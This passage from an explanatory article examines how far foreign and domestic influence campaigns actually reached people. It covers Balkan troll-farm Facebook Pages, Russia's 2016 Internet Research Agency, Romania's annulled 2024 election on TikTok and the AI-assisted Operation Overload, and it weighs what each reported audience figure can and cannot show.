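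Allen counted about 15,000 Pages with mostly American audiences that people in Kosovo and Macedonia were running, according to the passages that the blog Guild of Scientific Troubadours (2021) quotes. He treated them as one Page for comparison, and together they reached 140 million Americans a month. Salon's *Facebook allowed trolls to reach 140 million Americans a month* (2021) reports that this made them 40% larger than any other Page on Facebook. They mainly targeted Christians, Black Americans and Native Americans. (Sydney Business Insights dates the 140 million to the run-up to the 2016 election, but the figure is from 2019.)

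The best-known finding is that 75% of the people reached, about 105 million a month, had never followed any of the Pages. According to the MIT Technology Review article, which Iroon.com excerpted beside *Cartoon by Tomas*, the Pages achieved this reach "not through user choice" but mainly because of Facebook's design and its engagement-based ranking.

The 75% figure alone can't show whether people saw the posts through Facebook's recommendations or through friends. Ruth doesn't follow the Page that posted the water story, so she would count among the 75% whether Facebook recommended the post to her, Daniel reshared it, or somebody copied the link into a group she had joined. The published accounts of Allen's report don't break down the exposure by route.

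The 2020 records suggest that reshares could account for much of it. The second Kosovo network, which came from one of the same two countries, reached 97% of its audience through outside reshares. That figure describes one network a year later, so it shouldn't be applied to 15,000 Pages. But the case shows that a Page can reach millions of people who don't follow it without the platform recommending its posts to them.

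Allen's criticism of Facebook doesn't depend entirely on the answer. If Daniel reshared a troll farm's post, he and Facebook would both have contributed to Ruth seeing it, because Facebook's software still determined whether the post appeared near the top of her feed. At the time, the software ranked posts partly by the reactions they were predicted to get as people reshared them further.

Allen's 140 million is also hard to compare with the 37 million in Appel and colleagues' study. Allen's figure covers one month and includes every Page of this kind he found, whatever it posted. The 37 million covers nearly eight months but includes only networks Meta had caught. Among the financial networks, it includes only those an informal team had flagged for posting about US politics. Facebook may also have removed many of the Pages between the two periods. It said it was already investigating such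 networks when Allen wrote his report and had acted against them since, but MIT Technology Review found five of the Pages still active in 2021.

### Russia's campaign in 2016

The Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that posed as American activists, ran the most famous campaign of this kind. According to figures that Facebook, Twitter and Google gave Congress in 2017, the agency posted over 131,000 messages on Twitter and 1,100 videos on YouTube, and its Facebook posts reached an estimated 126 million users in the United States (Fortune, 2017).

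That estimate is looser than the one for 2020. Facebook told Congress that the agency's posts had gone directly into the feeds of about 29 million people over two years. It arrived at the figure of 126 million by adding people who might have received a post because someone else had shared, liked or followed it. More than three-quarters of the 126 million therefore came from Facebook's estimate of how far the posts had spread through social ties. Facebook did not claim that all of these people had seen a post.

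Eady and colleagues (2023) studied the Russian campaign on Twitter by combining a survey of about 1,500 Americans with the posts that could have appeared in their timelines. One percent of the users accounted for 70% of the potential exposure to Russian posts, and strong Republicans had much more potential exposure than strong Democrats. On a typical day in the last month of the election campaign, posts from national news media and politicians far outnumbered the Russian posts.

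The researchers had surveyed the same people in April and October 2016. They found no meaningful relationship between exposure to the Russian accounts and changes in attitudes, polarization or voting. This is reasonable evidence against a large effect of these tweets on ordinary users. It doesn't rule out a small effect, and it doesn't cover Facebook, Instagram or the emails that Russian intelligence stole and leaked, which reached people mainly through news coverage.

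### Romania's 2024 election on TikTok

These records all come from platforms where people mostly saw posts from accounts they followed or people they knew. TikTok's main feed consists largely of recommendations, so a campaign there can reach people without going through their friends.

Călin Georgescu, a nationalist with little support in most polls, won the first round of Romania's presidential election on November 24, 2024, with about 23% of the vote. He had campaigned heavily on TikTok and declared zero campaign spending. On December 4 the sitting president released intelligence documents about the online campaign, and two days later the Constitutional Court annulled the election.

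According to the documents, about 25,000 TikTok accounts became very active in the two weeks before the vote. Almost 800 of them were created in 2016 but had done little before those two weeks. The organizers used the messaging app Telegram to tell people what to post and how to avoid TikTok's checks. The documents also describe one TikTok user paying $381,000 to people who promoted Georgescu.

Coordinated likes and comments could have made his videos look popular to the recommendation system, which might then have shown them to more people. Paid influencers could also have helped because they already had audiences. Many Romanians may also have been angry with the main parties and liked what he said, in which case TikTok's system would have recommended his videos anyway. All three explanations could be true, and nobody has published the data needed to separate their effects.

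The figure of 25,000 accounts measures the size of the operation but not how many people it reached. Videos with Georgescu's name in their hashtags had tens of millions of views, but that total includes repeat views, as well as views of news reports and of videos posted by sincere supporters and critics. No data equivalent to Meta's 2020 records has been made public to show how many people saw a video because of the coordinated accounts.

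It is also unclear who was responsible. The Romanian documents compared the campaign with Russian operations in neighbouring countries, and officials blamed a state actor, but the released files contained no direct proof that Russia had organized it. Russia denied interfering. The news site Snoop then reported that Romania's tax authority had traced payments for one influencer campaign to the National Liberal Party, a mainstream rival. The party said it had paid for a general message about voting and that others had turned the campaign to Georgescu's advantage.

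In December 2024 the European Commission opened an investigation into whether TikTok had done enough to protect its recommendation system from manipulation. TikTok said it had removed several covert networks and treated Georgescu's account like those of other candidates.

### Operation Overload and AI-generated content

Generative AI makes posts cheaper to produce, but this can do little to enlarge a campaign's audience, as the pro-Russian campaign Operation Overload shows. The campaign makes fake videos and images that carry the logos of news outlets, universities and other trusted organizations, and in some videos it has used AI to imitate real people's voices. It posts the material on Telegram, X and other platforms, and emails it to journalists and fact-checkers, apparently to waste their time or get them to mention it.

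The research groups CheckFirst and Reset Tech reported in 2025 that the campaign produced 587 different items between September 2024 and May 2025, up from 230 between July 2023 and June 2024. They attributed the increase largely to AI tools that anyone can use.

Its audience did not grow in the same way. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue examined the campaign's posts on X from early 2025 and found that most had drawn little attention from real users. The main exception was a video that imitated the entertainment channel E! News and falsely claimed that the US aid agency USAID had paid celebrities to visit Ukraine. The video had more than four million views, and Elon Musk and Donald Trump Jr. had both shared it.

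Automated accounts can inflate view counts, so four million views may represent far fewer people. Researchers broadly agree that the campaign serves Russian interests, and Microsoft tracks it as a Russian operation, but there is weaker public evidence about which organization runs it.

The video spread much as Rally Forge's posts did, through accounts that were not part of the campaign. But most of the people who saw Musk's post either followed him as a celebrity or saw it because X recommended it to them. They were not his friends or relatives.
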